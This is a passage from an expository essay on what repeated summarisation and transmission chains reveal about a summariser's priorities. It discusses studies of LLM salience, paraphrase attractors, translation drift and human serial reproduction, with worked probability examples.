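An identification experiment presents the same few stimuli repeatedly, but documents are rarely identical, so nobody can count how often a given summary came from each possible text. Trienes and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models*, avoided this problem by checking which questions a summary answers. They use "salience" to mean how important a piece of information is to the summariser.

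The study tested 13 language models from 2023 and 2024, including versions of Llama, Mistral and GPT-4o. The texts were 200 abstracts of randomised medical trials, 185 related-work sections from papers on language processing, 106 discussion sections from astrophysics papers and 90 meeting transcripts. The study used these because the models were unlikely to have seen many summaries of such texts in training. Each model summarised each document five times at each of five lengths: 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 words.

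GPT-4o generated questions that most documents of each type would answer, such as which condition a trial treated. Another model answered the questions from the full document and split the answers into single claims. A third program then checked which claims each summary supported. A question counted as more salient if even short summaries answered it.

The models' summaries showed a clear order of priority. Ten-word summaries of trials usually gave the focus of the study and the condition, while the study design and statistical significance mostly appeared only in summaries of 100 words or more. This order did not simply follow how common the information was. Only 26 percent of the abstracts covered adverse effects, but the summaries of those abstracts regularly mentioned them.

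Different runs of the same model largely agreed about which claims to include, with scores of about 0.80 on trials and 0.75 on the other texts (1 is perfect agreement). Models from the same family did not consistently agree more with each other than with models from other families. This could be because the texts determined which claims the models included, as supporters of natural abstractions would expect, or because the developers had used similar training data.

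Trienes and colleagues then asked the models to rate the importance of each question from 1 to 5. They asked 18 experts to do the same, including physicians for the medical trials. The table gives average rank correlations, with 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. The last column shows the results for random summaries of the same lengths (and random ratings, where needed).

| Comparison | Language models | Random baseline |
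|---|---|---|
| One set of summaries with another by the same model | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| Summaries with the model's own ratings | 0.33 | 0.02 |
| Summaries with the experts' ratings | 0.24 | 0.22 |

The models' ratings were a poor guide to their summaries. GPT-4o-mini did best, at 0.56. For example, the models rated the statistical results of a trial 4 out of 5 for importance, but those results had a salience of only 2.5 on the same scale in their summaries. All three physicians rated them 5. If a summariser's stated priorities differ this much from its actual ones, asking it for its distortion measure is no substitute for inferring the measure from its summaries.

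The random baseline casts doubt on two other results. Random summaries ranked the questions almost as consistently as the models did. Some answers take up more of a document or are easier to support with an isolated sentence, so even a random selection tends to include them. A correlation of 0.98 is therefore weaker evidence of the models' priorities than it appears. On average, the models also matched the experts hardly better than chance, and on medical trials the random summaries did slightly better than the models (0.31 against 0.25). The exception was meeting transcripts, where four of the models scored between 0.51 and 0.59 and the random summaries scored 0.16.

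The experts are an uncertain standard too. They agreed fairly well with each other about meetings (0.60) but hardly at all about astrophysics (0.16). Trienes and colleagues caution that the ratings show what people think is important, which may differ from what they include when they write summaries.

### From salience to a distortion measure

The salience scores are not yet a distortion measure, partly because a summary can omit something the reader will guess. One physician gave the lowest rating to the question of how a trial selected and divided its participants, commenting "Not necessary as fairly standardized". Another gave it a 4 and called it crucial for judging the study's validity. The first physician was describing how predictable the answer is, while the second was describing how much it matters. A language model could leave the answer out of a short summary because it is predictable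 or because it matters little.

Counting how often a summariser mentions a fact can also give a different result from Lemma 4. Suppose a summariser of the two-fact report states one fact correctly each time, and picks A nine times out of ten regardless of what the report contains. Most people would say that it considers A more important. But each summary leaves two equally likely reports, so p(t|s) is ½ whether it mentions A or B, and the formula gives both kinds of summary the same distortion. The preference for A appears only in the summary prior. The formula gives different distortions only if the summariser's choice of fact depends on the text, for example if it mentions the brake more often when the brake has failed.

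To separate importance from habit and predictability, an experimenter could write the reports to be summarised. Each report would answer the same several yes/no questions in sentences of equal length, with each answer independent of the others, and the summary would have room for only one answer. The summariser would first see enough reports to learn how often each answer occurs. If it usually reported the answer to question A, the experimenter would then make that answer more and more predictable and record when the summariser switched to reporting the answer to another question, B.

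If a mistake about A is three times as serious as one about B, and B is "yes" half the time, the switch should come when A is "yes" in five reports out of six. The expected loss from leaving out A, 3 × 1/6, then equals the expected loss from leaving out B, 1 × 1/2. A second experiment with B and a third fact, C, might show that a mistake about B is twice as serious as one about C. A mistake about A should then be six times as serious as one about C, so if C is "yes" half the time, the switch between A and C should come when A is "yes" in eleven reports out of twelve.

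Because the facts are independent and the sentences equally long, the text provides no other reason to prefer one fact. If the summariser switches from A at a very different point than predicted, no single set of weights describes its choices. If it never switches, however predictable A becomes, it is following a habit and not trying to prevent wrong guesses. If the predictions succeed, the experimenter can repeat the test with an insurer as the reader, and then with a historian. Weights that changed with the reader would support the third view, and weights that stayed the same for every reader would support the first.

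## What repeating the compression adds to a single summary

An analyst can run all of these tests on single summaries, without feeding one back to the summariser. Repeating the compression is useful only if it shows something that single summaries don't.

### How quickly the two facts disappear

Take the two-fact report again, with weights of 3 and 1 and β = 1, and suppose that the error rates of 4.7 percent for A and 26.9 percent for B stay the same in every round. These rates do not simply add up over a chain, because a second mistake about the same fact restores the original answer. Call the probability of being right minus the probability of being wrong the advantage over guessing. With an error rate of ε, each round multiplies this advantage by 1 − 2ε, so the probability of a wrong answer after n rounds is

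½ [1 − (1 − 2ε)ⁿ]

| Rounds | A wrong | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 26.9% |
| 2 | 9.0% | 39.3% |
| 5 | 19.6% | 48.9% |
| 10 | 31.5% | 49.98% |
| 50 | 49.7% | 50.0% |

As the chain loses both facts, it exaggerates the difference between them. A single summary carries four and a half times as much information about A as about B. The tenth carries about 700,000 times as much, although the weights are still 3 and 1. An analyst could in theory work backwards from the tenth summary to the weights, but would need about twenty million chains just to distinguish B's error rate from chance.

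The number of rounds a fact lasts grows exponentially with its weight. A fact with a weight of 3 loses half its advantage over guessing in about 7 rounds, one with a weight of 5 in about 51, and one with a weight of 10 in about 7,600. A single summary gets a fact with a weight of 4 right 98.2 percent of the time and one with a weight of 8 right 99.97 percent of the time. After 100 rounds, the figures are 51 and 97 percent. A long chain therefore separates facts above a threshold weight from facts below it, and erases the differences within each group. The threshold rises with the number of rounds.

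A fact lasts forever only if the summariser has no chance of getting it wrong. Under the exponential rule, any finite penalty leaves some chance of error because exp(−βd) never reaches zero, though a penalty of 30 would preserve an answer for trillions of rounds.

Chains also make rare mistakes easier to see. With an error rate of one in a thousand, most batches of a few hundred summaries contain no mistake, but after 100 rounds about 9 percent of chains have the wrong answer. But a chain of 100 rounds takes as many summaries as 100 separate tests and contains the same expected number of mistakes.

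If the summariser follows one rule and has no memory of earlier rounds, the probabilities q(s|t) determine what a chain of any length will do. Repetition then cannot reveal anything missing from a complete table of these probabilities. But nobody has such a table for real documents, and a chain tests the summariser on its own summaries, which an analyst might not have thought to try. The no-memory condition also matters. Chazelle and Wang (2016) remark in *Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning* that chains of people redrawing a picture from memory fail if the same person does every redrawing.

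### Which texts can lead to which

Whether a chain of summaries eventually loses all information about the original depends on which texts the summariser can turn into which others. A closed class is a set of texts that the chain cannot leave once it enters, and in which any text can lead to any other, perhaps after several rounds. In the two-fact report at β = 1, any answer can turn into any other, so all four reports form one class and the limit contains no information about the original. If the summariser copies A exactly, there are two classes, one for each answer about A. The chain cannot cross between them, so it keeps one bit of information about the original, the answer about A, however many rounds are run.

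The class that a chain has entered is a deterministic constraint in the sense of *The Telephone Theorem*, because we can read the same class from any later summary. If a summariser reverses the answer about A in every round, the answer is wrong after one round and right after two, but anyone who knows the number of rounds can recover the original. *Making the Telephone Theorem and Its Proof Precise* covers this case by letting the function that identifies the surviving information change from one round to the next.

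A text may also lead to several classes. Suppose a report says that the brake and the signal both failed, and the summary has room for only one. The summariser mentions the brake 70 percent of the time and the signal 30 percent of the time, then copies whichever sentence it wrote in every later round. A single chain ends with one sentence and doesn't show how close the choice was. Across many chains from the same report, about 70 percent end with the brake and 30 percent with the signal, so the spread of results can preserve a graded preference that no single final text shows.

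Under Arda and Yener's definition, a summariser never lengthens a text. All the texts in a closed class must therefore have the same length, because the summariser could not return from a shorter text to a longer one. Once a chain has settled, it can repeat or reword a text but no longer shorten it.

### Classes that follow gaps

The classes depend on the summariser's behaviour, which seems to favour the view that a chain reveals the summariser. Defenders of natural abstractions can reply that many summarisers would produce the same classes. Suppose a summariser may replace any of the earlier numbers 0, 1, 10 and 11 with any of the four that lies within some tolerance of it. For every whole-number tolerance from 1 to 8, the classes are {0, 1} and {10, 11}. Some of these summarisers accept eight times as much error as others, but they all preserve the same distinction because of the gap between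 1 and 10. With 0, 1, 2 and 3, a tolerance of 1 is enough to join everything into one class.

The gap has a similar effect on a summariser that follows the exponential rule, although no class is strictly closed. With absolute error as the distortion, β = 1 and equal prior probabilities, the summariser confuses the two numbers within a pair 27 percent of the time, but crosses the gap only about once in 12,000 rounds. Any chain that someone is likely to run therefore preserves only which pair the number came from.

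A summariser that cares only about whether a number is odd would still draw the classes {0, 10} and {1, 11}. The example also works because the summariser can write only numbers that occur in the source. If it could also write the numbers from 2 to 9, a tolerance of 1 would let it cross the gap one step at a time. With texts, a writer can compose an intermediate report that no source ever produced. The gap constrains the chain only if the summariser is very unlikely to write such reports, perhaps because it has learned from similar documents. In that case, the structure of the source affects the chain through the summary prior.

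### The long-run distribution of a simple chain

A small model shows how the prior and the distortion measure combine. Texts and summaries come from the same set, the summary prior q stays fixed, and the distortion is symmetrical, so d(x,y) = d(y,x). In each round the summariser replaces x with y with probability

P(y|x) = q(y) exp(−β d(x,y)) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the sum of q(y) exp(−β d(x,y)) over all y. To find the distribution that no longer changes, try π(x) = q(x) Z(x) / C, with C chosen to make the total 1. The long-run frequency of moves from x to y is then

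π(x) P(y|x) = q(x) q(y) exp(−β d(x,y)) / C

because Z(x) cancels. Exchanging x and y leaves the right-hand side unchanged, so the chain moves from x to y exactly as often as from y to x. Mathematicians call this detailed balance. Every text gains as much probability as it loses, and π is therefore a fixed point. If every text has a positive prior and every distortion is finite, it is the only one, and the chain approaches it from any starting text.

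With two texts, a prior of 0.8 for the first and 0.2 for the second, a distortion of 1 for changing one into the other and β = 1, the sums are

Z(1) = 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.368 = 0.874
Z(2) = 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.368 = 0.494

Multiplying by the priors gives 0.699 and 0.099, and dividing each by their total gives about 0.88 and 0.12. The starting text soon has almost no effect, because each round keeps only 32 percent of the difference it made, leaving about a third of one percent after five rounds.

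| β | Second text becomes first, per round | First text becomes second, per round | Long-run share of first text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| 1 | 60% | 8% | 88% |
| 3 | 17% | 1.2% | 93% |

A summariser that takes more care with each text therefore ends up favouring the common text more. Greater care makes changes in both directions rarer, but it reduces changes away from the common text by a larger factor. As β grows, the common text's share approaches 94 percent, the value squaring the priors would give, and the chain takes longer to get there.

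The factor Z(x) is large for a text with many probable texts close to it, so the distortion measure affects the result even when the prior is flat. Suppose three texts have equal priors and β = 1. Two are at a distortion of 1 from each other, and the third is at a distortion of 5 from both. In the long run, the isolated text appears 27 percent of the time and each of the others 37 percent.

An observer who saw only the final texts could not separate the two influences. In the two-text example, a long-run share of 88 percent fits any prior from about 0.73 to 0.88, given a suitable β. The probabilities from a single round are more informative. Four of them can be combined in a ratio where the summary priors cancel, which gives the total penalty of 2 for the two possible changes. The prior can then be calculated from the same probabilities.

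### Learners who return to their prior

The best-known theorem about such chains gives a simpler answer. In *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, Griffiths and Kalish (2007) studied how a language changes as each generation learns it from the one before. Each learner hears some sentences, infers a language from them, and produces new sentences for the next learner. All learners share a prior p(h) over languages and know the probability p(d|h) that a speaker of language h produces the data d. They use Bayes' theorem to compute each language's posterior probability, then choose a language at random according to those probabilities.

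Griffiths and Kalish proved that the distribution of languages converges to the prior. If the current speakers' languages already follow the prior, their sentences have exactly the probabilities that the next learner expects, and the learner's posterior probabilities, averaged over those sentences, equal the prior again. The prior is therefore a fixed point, and it is the only one as long as learners can get from any language to any other. The amount of data passed on affects how long the chain takes to converge but not where it ends.

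The simple summariser has nearly the same rule but settles at 88 percent instead of its prior of 80. With two texts, its rule is the posterior of someone who believes that each text has a 26.9 percent chance of having been swapped for the other. That belief is correct in the language chain, where speakers do make errors, but nobody alters the text between rounds in the summary chain. The summariser therefore keeps correcting for errors that never occurred, and each correction pushes it towards the more common text. If someone did swap the texts 26.9 percent of the time before passing them on, the chain would settle at 80 percent.

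Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, had to meet this condition to estimate GPT-4's expectations with the theorem. To find its prior for men's lifespans, they asked it to predict a man's lifespan from his current age. A program then drew a new age at random between 1 and the prediction and started the next round. This draw supplied the noise the theorem needs. The method also assumes that the model's answers approximate samples from a Bayesian posterior. Ordinary iterated summarisation has no random draw between rounds, so we cannot assume that its final texts follow the summariser's prior.

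Even where the theorem applies, it does not identify what the learner considers important. A prior over languages describes how readily a learner adopts each one, and Griffiths and Kalish include in it factors such as limits on working memory. The counterpart in a chain of summaries is the summary prior, which covers stock phrases and habits. A chain that converged to this prior would reveal something about the summariser, as the first view predicts, but not its distortion measure.

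### Choosing the most probable answer

The result changes if learners always pick the most probable language instead of sampling. Griffiths and Kalish work through a case with two languages that agree in some situations. When a sentence fits both languages equally well, a learner who samples picks the favoured language with its prior probability, while one who maximises picks it every time, however slight the preference. If the languages agree half the time and speakers make mistakes 5 percent of the time, the favoured language ends up with a share of 95.5 percent for any prior above 50 and below 95 percent. Within that range, the strength of the preference can no longer be inferred from the final share, which depends on how often the languages agree and how often speakers make mistakes.

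The difference is even sharper when the two-text summariser always writes the most probable summary. At β = 1, it turns the second text into the first in one step, and the chain never changes again. Once β exceeds about 1.39, it copies both texts exactly, however long the chain runs. The prior and the penalties are the same in both cases, so the small change in β alone determines whether the chain preserves the original text or loses all information about which text it started from.

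### Contact with the world

Perfors and Navarro (2011), in *Language evolution is shaped by the structure of the world*, object that the convergence theorem assumes languages carry no expectations about which events occur. If a language does carry them, merely observing the world makes some languages more probable than others. Provided that each learner sees a representative sample of events, the long-run probability of language h is then approximately

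π(h) = Σ P(h|x) Q(x), summed over the events x

where Q(x) is how often those events really occur. With no observations this reduces to the prior, and with more of them the world has a greater influence.

They tested the idea with chains of 20 people, using invented words for 36 squares that varied in size and shade. The final words divided the squares mainly by size when the sizes had a gap in the middle, and mainly by shade when the shades had one. The results agreed with the prediction, though there were only two chains for each arrangement.

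This supports the view that structure in the world can shape what survives, but the evidence does not apply directly to summaries. Every participant saw the squares as well as the previous person's words. In iterated summarisation, only the first round works from the source, so later rounds have no source text to correct errors against. A method that returns to the document each time, like the one Brach and colleagues built, is closer to the experiment with squares.

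More careful copying can also preserve the original. Chazelle and Wang prove that a chain of Bayesian learners can keep a language indefinitely, with a probability as close to 1 as desired, if the amount of data passed on grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds. The equivalent for the two-fact report is to raise β slowly, for example by setting it to 1 + ⅔ ln t in round t, so that it reaches about 2.5 in the tenth round and 4.1 in the hundredth. Mistakes about A then become rare so quickly that the answer stays right in at least 92 percent of chains, however long they run. Mistakes about B become rarer too slowly to stop the chain from losing B. Under this schedule, a fact keeps some advantage over guessing forever if its weight is above 1.5, and otherwise that advantage shrinks to zero.

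### Similar habits with different long-run results

The average result of one round can be a poor predictor of the result that repeated rounds converge on. *The cognitive roots of regularization in language* (Ferdinand, Kirby and Smith, 2017) studied people's tendency to make variable material more regular. Some participants saw two invented words used for one object in some ratio, such as six to four, and then named the object ten times. Others saw marbles of two colours drawn from a container and predicted further draws. In both tasks, some participants had to track six objects or containers instead of one.

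Ferdinand and colleagues used responses from 512 people to estimate the probability that each ratio would lead to every other ratio. They then calculated where a long chain would settle, without running the chains. The table gives the remaining variation in bits per object or container. A ratio of five to five has one bit of variation, and a ratio of ten to zero has none.

| Task | After one round | In the limit |
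|---|---|---|
| Marbles, one container | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| Marbles, six containers | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| Words, one object | 0.48 | 0.16 |
| Words, six objects | 0.32 | 0.24 |

The task with six containers of marbles and the task with one object and two names produced almost the same amount of variation after one round, but very different amounts in the limit of many rounds. The two word tasks also switched places in which produced more variation. People naming a single object rarely departed from a completely regular pattern once they had seen one, so a chain that reached the point of using one name all ten times tended to stay there. Ferdinand and colleagues conclude that the regularity of a language after many generations may not match the biases of the people who learned it.

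This is a reason not to treat the final summary as a direct picture of the summariser's priorities. A summariser with a mild preference that it never reverses can end up with a more extreme result than one with a stronger preference that it sometimes abandons. But the calculation predicted the limit from one-round behaviour alone, using the full set of transition probabilities. The average amount of regularisation did not predict it. The predictions also depend on rare events. Ferdinand and colleagues added a small probability to every transition, because otherwise the chain could never have left any extreme ratio that no participant had altered.

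Participants showed no bias towards regularity when they estimated the ratios they had seen, but they regularised when they produced answers. A chain can therefore lose variation that everyone in it noticed. Similarly, a fact may disappear from a chain of summaries even if the summariser understood it each time it read it.

### When a summary of a summary is as good

So far each round has used texts of the same kind and length. People more often repeat a summary to make it shorter, by cutting a report to a page and then the page to a paragraph. The result may be worse than a paragraph written directly from the report. In *Successive Refinement of Information*, Equitz and Cover (1991) answered whether it has to be by starting with the shorter description. They asked when a sender can transmit a rough description first and add detail later, so that the description is optimal for its number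 of bits at both stages.

Their theorem is that this is possible exactly when some optimal fine description and some optimal coarse one form a Markov chain:

text → fine summary → coarse summary

Someone who has only the fine summary must be able to produce the coarse one, making random choices if necessary, with the same probabilities as someone working optimally from the text. When this condition holds, the best short summary of the fine summary is as good as the best short summary of the original.

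Equitz and Cover show that an optimal coarse description can be made from an optimal finer one for any finite set of symbols if all mistakes are equally serious, and for normally distributed signals with squared error. This fails for three symbols, 1, 2 and 3, with absolute error, when 1 and 3 are equally common and 2 occurs less than about 17 percent of the time. At certain rates, the optimal fine description uses only 1 and 3, while an optimal coarser one also uses 2. The fine description lacks the information needed to put the 2s in the right places.

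These results concern long blocks of symbols. With single items, compressing in stages can more easily do worse than compressing once. For one normally distributed number, the best division into eight intervals does not just split the best four, because a boundary at 0.98 standard deviations from the mean moves to 1.05. Word limits can cause a similar problem in summaries. Suppose fact A takes 60 words and is worth 10, while B and C take 50 words each and are worth 7 each. The best 100-word summary contains B and C, and the best 60-word summary contains A. Shortening the 100-word summary to 60 words leaves only B or C, so the result is worth 7 instead of 10. A reader of the final summary might conclude that the summariser considered A unimportant, although A was the most important fact in the report.

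The two-fact report meets the condition, but a second summary can still be worse than a direct one. Suppose the first summary uses β = 2 and the second is meant to be as good as a direct summary at β = 1. If the second round applies the rule for β = 1, its errors add to those of the first, and the final summary is wrong about B 32 percent of the time, compared with 27 percent for the direct summary. To match the direct summary, the second round should get A wrong 4.5 percent of the time and B wrong 19.7 percent of the time. An analyst who inferred the weights from the second round alone would then get a ratio of about 2.2 instead of the true 3, because those error rates are adjusted for the errors made in the first round.

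### Separating the source from the summariser

An experimenter could test whether repetition matters for a particular summariser by writing reports with a few independent facts and measuring how often each fact changes in one round, including rounds that start from the summariser's own output. Those rates predict the result of a long chain. If the actual result matches, repetition has only magnified what the single summaries already showed. A mismatch would mean that the summariser's rule changes along the way, for instance because it remembers earlier rounds. Separately, comparing a 50-word text from the end of a chain with a 50-word summary written directly from the report would show how much was lost by going through the intermediate versions.

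To find out whether the surviving distinctions come from the source, an experimenter has to change the source. The experimenter could train copies of several summarisers on accident reports in which either the brake or the signal failed, but never both, and train other copies on a collection that also includes many accidents with both failures. Each copy would then start chains of summaries from the same reports. If all the summarisers keep the two kinds of accident apart after the first training but mix them after the second, the boundary comes from the absence of accidents with both failures in the first collection. The boundary comes from the summariser if each one keeps its own boundary whichever collection it was trained on.

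## What experiments on chains of rewriting show

Retraining several summarisers on specially written collections would be expensive. A cheaper experiment is to give a text to a person or a language model, ask for a new version, pass that version to the next person or model, and compare the results with the original. Psychologists call this a transmission chain. The task is often to paraphrase, translate or retell the text, which does not always shorten it.

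If one model repeatedly rewrites many different texts and the chains become alike, the similarity must come from the model or the task, because the texts were different. When many models start from one text and end with the same content, that content may have survived because of the text itself, or because the models share a tendency to keep it.

Suppose two summarisers have room for one of two facts, A or B, and each picks A nine times out of ten, regardless of what is in the report. They will pick the same fact in 82 reports out of 100 (A in 81 and B in 1). An analyst can check for this by comparing the first summariser's choice for one report with the second's choice for a different report. If the two still match 82 percent of the time, their agreement doesn't depend on differences between the reports.

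### Paraphrases that alternate between two forms

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, asked eight language models to paraphrase 1,000 English sentences repeatedly, for 15 rounds. The models included GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and versions of Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Mistral. Newer models have since superseded all of them. In each round, the model wrote ten candidate paraphrases of each sentence, and the experimenters used the one to which it gave the highest probability as the input for the next round.

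They then compared each version Tᵢ with the version two rounds earlier. The distance d is the number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one version into the other, relative to their length. The degree of periodicity is

τ = 1 − the average of d(Tᵢ, Tᵢ₋₂) over rounds 3 to 15

| Model | τ |
|---|---|
| Llama3-70B | 0.60 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.71 |
| Llama3-8B | 0.72 |
| GPT-4o | 0.81 |
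| GPT-4o-mini | 0.83 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.86 |

A text that had stopped changing would also score 1, so τ alone does not show that the versions alternate. The evidence for this is that even-numbered versions resemble each other more than they resemble odd-numbered ones, and vice versa. In one chain that began with a sentence about the filibuster, a way of delaying votes in the United States Senate, GPT-4o-mini called the filibuster "a safeguard" in rounds 7 and 9 and "a protection" in round 8. The cycle is only approximate, since a score of 0.60 means versions two rounds apart still differ by 40 percent on this measure.

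There are two forms because the instruction requires a paraphrase to differ from the text the model is given. The model can't return that text unchanged, but it can return the version before it. When the experimenters also showed the model the previous version and asked for something different from both, the chains settled into a cycle of three forms. The number of forms therefore depends on the task, and the model's tendencies help determine which forms they are.

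Wang and colleagues ran further tests on paragraphs. The cycle persisted when they switched at random between four prompts, and when they alternated between four models. They also measured how well Llama3-8B could predict each new version from the one before when other models had written both, and its predictions improved as the rounds went on. They infer that many models tend towards a shared statistical optimum.

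Part of the effect may arise because the experimenters kept the most probable of ten candidates at every step, which favours predictable wording. Picking a candidate at random weakened the cycle. A prompt that required more varied grammar and syntax also weakened it, lowering GPT-4o-mini's score on paragraphs from 0.80 to 0.67.

A more basic limit is that paraphrasing, unlike compression, does not force a model to leave out facts, and the models with the strongest cycles tended to preserve meaning best. For a reader who cares only about meaning, the choice between two equivalent paraphrases depends on the summary prior. The experiment is therefore evidence that the models share habits of wording, but it provides little evidence about which facts they treat as important. It also gives a reason for caution about agreement between models, because their outputs became more predictable to one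 another while moving away from the wording of the human original.

### Many starting texts

Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, made the other comparison, with varied starting texts. They used 20 texts written by people, including scientific abstracts, news articles and hostile social media comments. Six models rephrased each text, continued it, or wrote a new one inspired by it. They ran five chains for each combination of text, model and task, which made 1,800 chains of 50 rounds each. Automatic tools scored every version for toxicity, positivity, difficulty and length.

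For each model and task, they fitted a line that predicts a score after 50 rounds from the score of the original:

final score = I + s × initial score

If s is 0, the prediction doesn't depend on the original. If s is between 0 and 1, applying the formula repeatedly leads to the value I/(1 − s), which Perez and colleagues call the position of an attractor, with strength 1 − s. For example, if I is 0.3 and s is 0.4 for positivity, which runs from −1 to 1, a text that starts at −0.8 is predicted to reach −0.02 after 50 rounds and 0.29 after 100, and to approach 0.5 with further rounds.

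Every combination of model, task and property had an attractor by this definition, but the definition is easy to meet. Even a model that only slightly toned down extreme texts would have one. A single line can also hide the fact that scores gather around more than one value. The positivity scores of the two Llama models gathered around two separate values, so the calculated attractor could lie between them, where few texts end up.

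The differences in strength are more informative. Continuing a text produced the strongest attraction and rephrasing it the weakest. In a follow-up with Llama3-8B, Perez and colleagues varied only how much change the prompt allowed, from "very minor" to "radical", and the attractors again became stronger with more freedom, except for length. The exponential rule predicts this. A looser instruction reduces the penalty for departing from the text, which has the same effect as lowering β and gives the summary prior more influence.

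In one example, GPT-3.5 started with a message of about 150 words from a Vietnam veteran to someone who had accused him of lying and mocked his war record. After 50 rounds of continuing the previous text, it had produced a tribute to a dead friend. After 50 rounds of writing something inspired by the previous text, it had produced advice on forming genuine connections. After 50 rounds of rephrasing, the message was about 50 words long and no longer included the insults the veteran had quoted, but he still ended the friendship over the accusation, the missing apology and the remarks about Vietnam. Rephrasing is the closest of these tasks to summarising, and here it preserved the subject of the original.

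All six models' rewrites moved towards a toxicity score near zero, whatever the starting text. The texts cannot explain this agreement, since some were chosen for their toxicity. Training on human preferences need not be the cause either. Perez and colleagues compared two models with their base versions, which had not been trained to follow instructions. That training strengthened the pull towards low toxicity but hardly changed the score the rewrites moved towards, perhaps because developers had already filtered the data.

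The differences between models support the view that the measure belongs to the summariser. Llama3-8B's attractor for positivity was roughly 0.3 to 0.45 lower than those of four other models. GPT-3.5 and Llama3-8B made texts shorter on average, while GPT-4o-mini and Mixtral made them longer. When Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B took turns in one chain, the attractor often lay between those of the two models on their own. If the texts alone determined the result, changing the model would have made no difference. But these scores describe tone and style, and two summaries with the same positivity could keep different facts.

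### Chains without a text to preserve

People's chains also become alike in how probable their sentences are. *Evaluating Models of Robust Word Recognition with Serial Reproduction* (2021) analyses a web-based game of Telephone with 2,999 spoken utterances. It divides the chains into four groups by the probability a language model assigned to the first sentence. The variance in probability between the groups fell to less than a quarter of its starting value under almost every language model used to measure it, and to about a tenth under several.

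The likely cause is the listeners' expectations about language, which again points to the people in the chain and not to the text. But someone who mishears a strange word as a common one has not judged the strange word unimportant, so this is mostly evidence about the prior.

The experiments by Zhu and Griffiths go further, because they contain almost no text that could explain agreement. In one, GPT-4 received the results of ten coin tosses and estimated how often the same coin would land heads in another hundred. A program used the estimate to generate ten new tosses for the next round. The starting coins had a 30, 50 or 70 percent chance of heads. After 12 rounds, most of the 100 chains had moved close to 0 or 100 percent.

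Earlier experiments with people had produced a similar U-shaped pattern, although Zhu and Griffiths could compare the two only by eye. Neither people nor GPT-4 could have found the pattern in the tosses, because the starting coins were not strongly biased and each later set of tosses was generated from the previous estimate. Their agreement must therefore come from expectations they already had. A supporter of natural abstractions could reply that both had learned these expectations from the world, where many processes do nearly always turn out the same way. The agreement would still be evidence about past experience, not about the material at the start of the chain.

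### Losses that depend on the route

A fact may disappear from a chain for reasons unrelated to the text or anyone's priorities. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had small language models translate English documents into another language and back 100 times. The documents were 100 to 200 words long, with 150 each from collections of book summaries, film scripts and news. Another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, divided the later versions into single claims and checked each against the original.

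The loss was slow when the other language was French, German or Dutch, and fastest when it was Thai. Mohamed and colleagues suggest that the models had seen less Thai in training. The documents and models were the same in each case, so the difference comes from the other language.

A news sentence that Llama-3.1-8B passed through Thai shows how facts change:

| Round | Vehicle | Money | What happened |
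|---|---|---|---|
| Original | A lorry | A car worth £50,000 | Slabs fell off and wrecked the car; the driver was fined |
| 10 | A bus | A $50,000 fine | A large rock came off at a bend |
| 50 | A bus | $50,000 in compensation | A large rock struck the bus, causing an explosion |
| 100 | A small car | $50,000 in compensation | A large rock hit the car, causing an explosion |

The figure 50,000 survived all 100 rounds, while the driver and the fine did not. The model probably did not treat the figure as the most important part of the story. Digits can pass between languages almost unchanged, so the figure may have lasted only because it was easy to copy. The last version is therefore not reliable evidence of what the model treated as important.

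Using several languages and models in one chain greatly sped up the loss. In three such arrangements, the original supported only 5 to 8 percent of the rewritten text's claims after ten rounds, and 4 percent after 100. The arrangements agreed at the end because almost nothing from the original was left. These percentages measure the later version's accuracy, not how much of the original it keeps, so a summary consisting of one true claim would score 100 percent.

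Mohamed and colleagues ran a smaller test in which models rephrased 30 news articles 100 times without translation. Accuracy was still falling at the end, whereas Wang and colleagues' paraphrases settled into a cycle within 15 rounds. How the models chose their words may explain some of the difference. Wang and colleagues always kept the most probable candidate, while Mohamed and colleagues used ordinary settings, which leave more to chance. When they removed nearly all the randomness from a French translation chain, accuracy dropped slightly in the first two rounds and then stayed level. A stricter prompt also preserved more facts.

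The same model can therefore settle quickly or drift for a hundred rounds, depending on a setting unrelated to what it treats as important. The models in this study had seven to nine billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and better translators would presumably lose less.

### Retelling stories in fewer words

The experiments closest to summarising use stories that get shorter as people retell them. The psychologist Frederic Bartlett made this method, called serial reproduction, well known in the 1930s. *Humans create more novelty than ChatGPT when asked to retell a story* (Breithaupt, Otenen and colleagues, 2024) describes how he had English participants retell "The War of the Ghosts", a story from a culture they did not know. The story became shorter and more coherent as it passed from person to person. One participant turned the ghosts into a tribe called "Ghosts". Once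 the story had reached a conventional form, it changed little.

Bartlett's study is the classic evidence that retellings show the expectations of the people who retell. It supports the first view in that sense, but a reteller may drop a detail because it is puzzling and hard to remember, even if it seemed important. Bartlett's participants also shared a culture, so their agreement doesn't show that the surviving parts were central to the original. Breithaupt and colleagues also cite research in which Americans passed on disgusting stories more faithfully, while Indians passed on happy stories more faithfully. If the text determined what survived, the two groups should have been equally faithful to the same kind of story.

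Breithaupt and colleagues used 116 stories from a familiar culture, each roughly 120 to 160 words long. The writers had been asked to make each story happy, mildly happy, mildly sad or sad without using words such as "happy". Each story went through three people in turn, who each read the version they received and then retold it on the next page. An early version of ChatGPT received the same instructions, with a separate account for each retelling.

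ChatGPT did most of the shortening in its first retelling and then changed little except the wording. People shortened the stories more gradually, and 55 to 60 percent of the concepts in each of their retellings were new. Some of this difference may come from the task, since people had to rely on memory while ChatGPT had the story in its prompt.

One story describes a lonely old man whose wife is often away caring for a grandchild. He likes to talk about politics with his neighbours, but they don't want to listen, so they say they have work to do. In ChatGPT's first retelling, the neighbours decline "due to work", which turns the excuse into a fact. The next two retellings repeat this, since the original meaning could not be recovered from the first. In the human chain, the talk about politics moved from the neighbours to the couple, and in the third version the wife prefers to be with her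 grandson because she and her husband argue.

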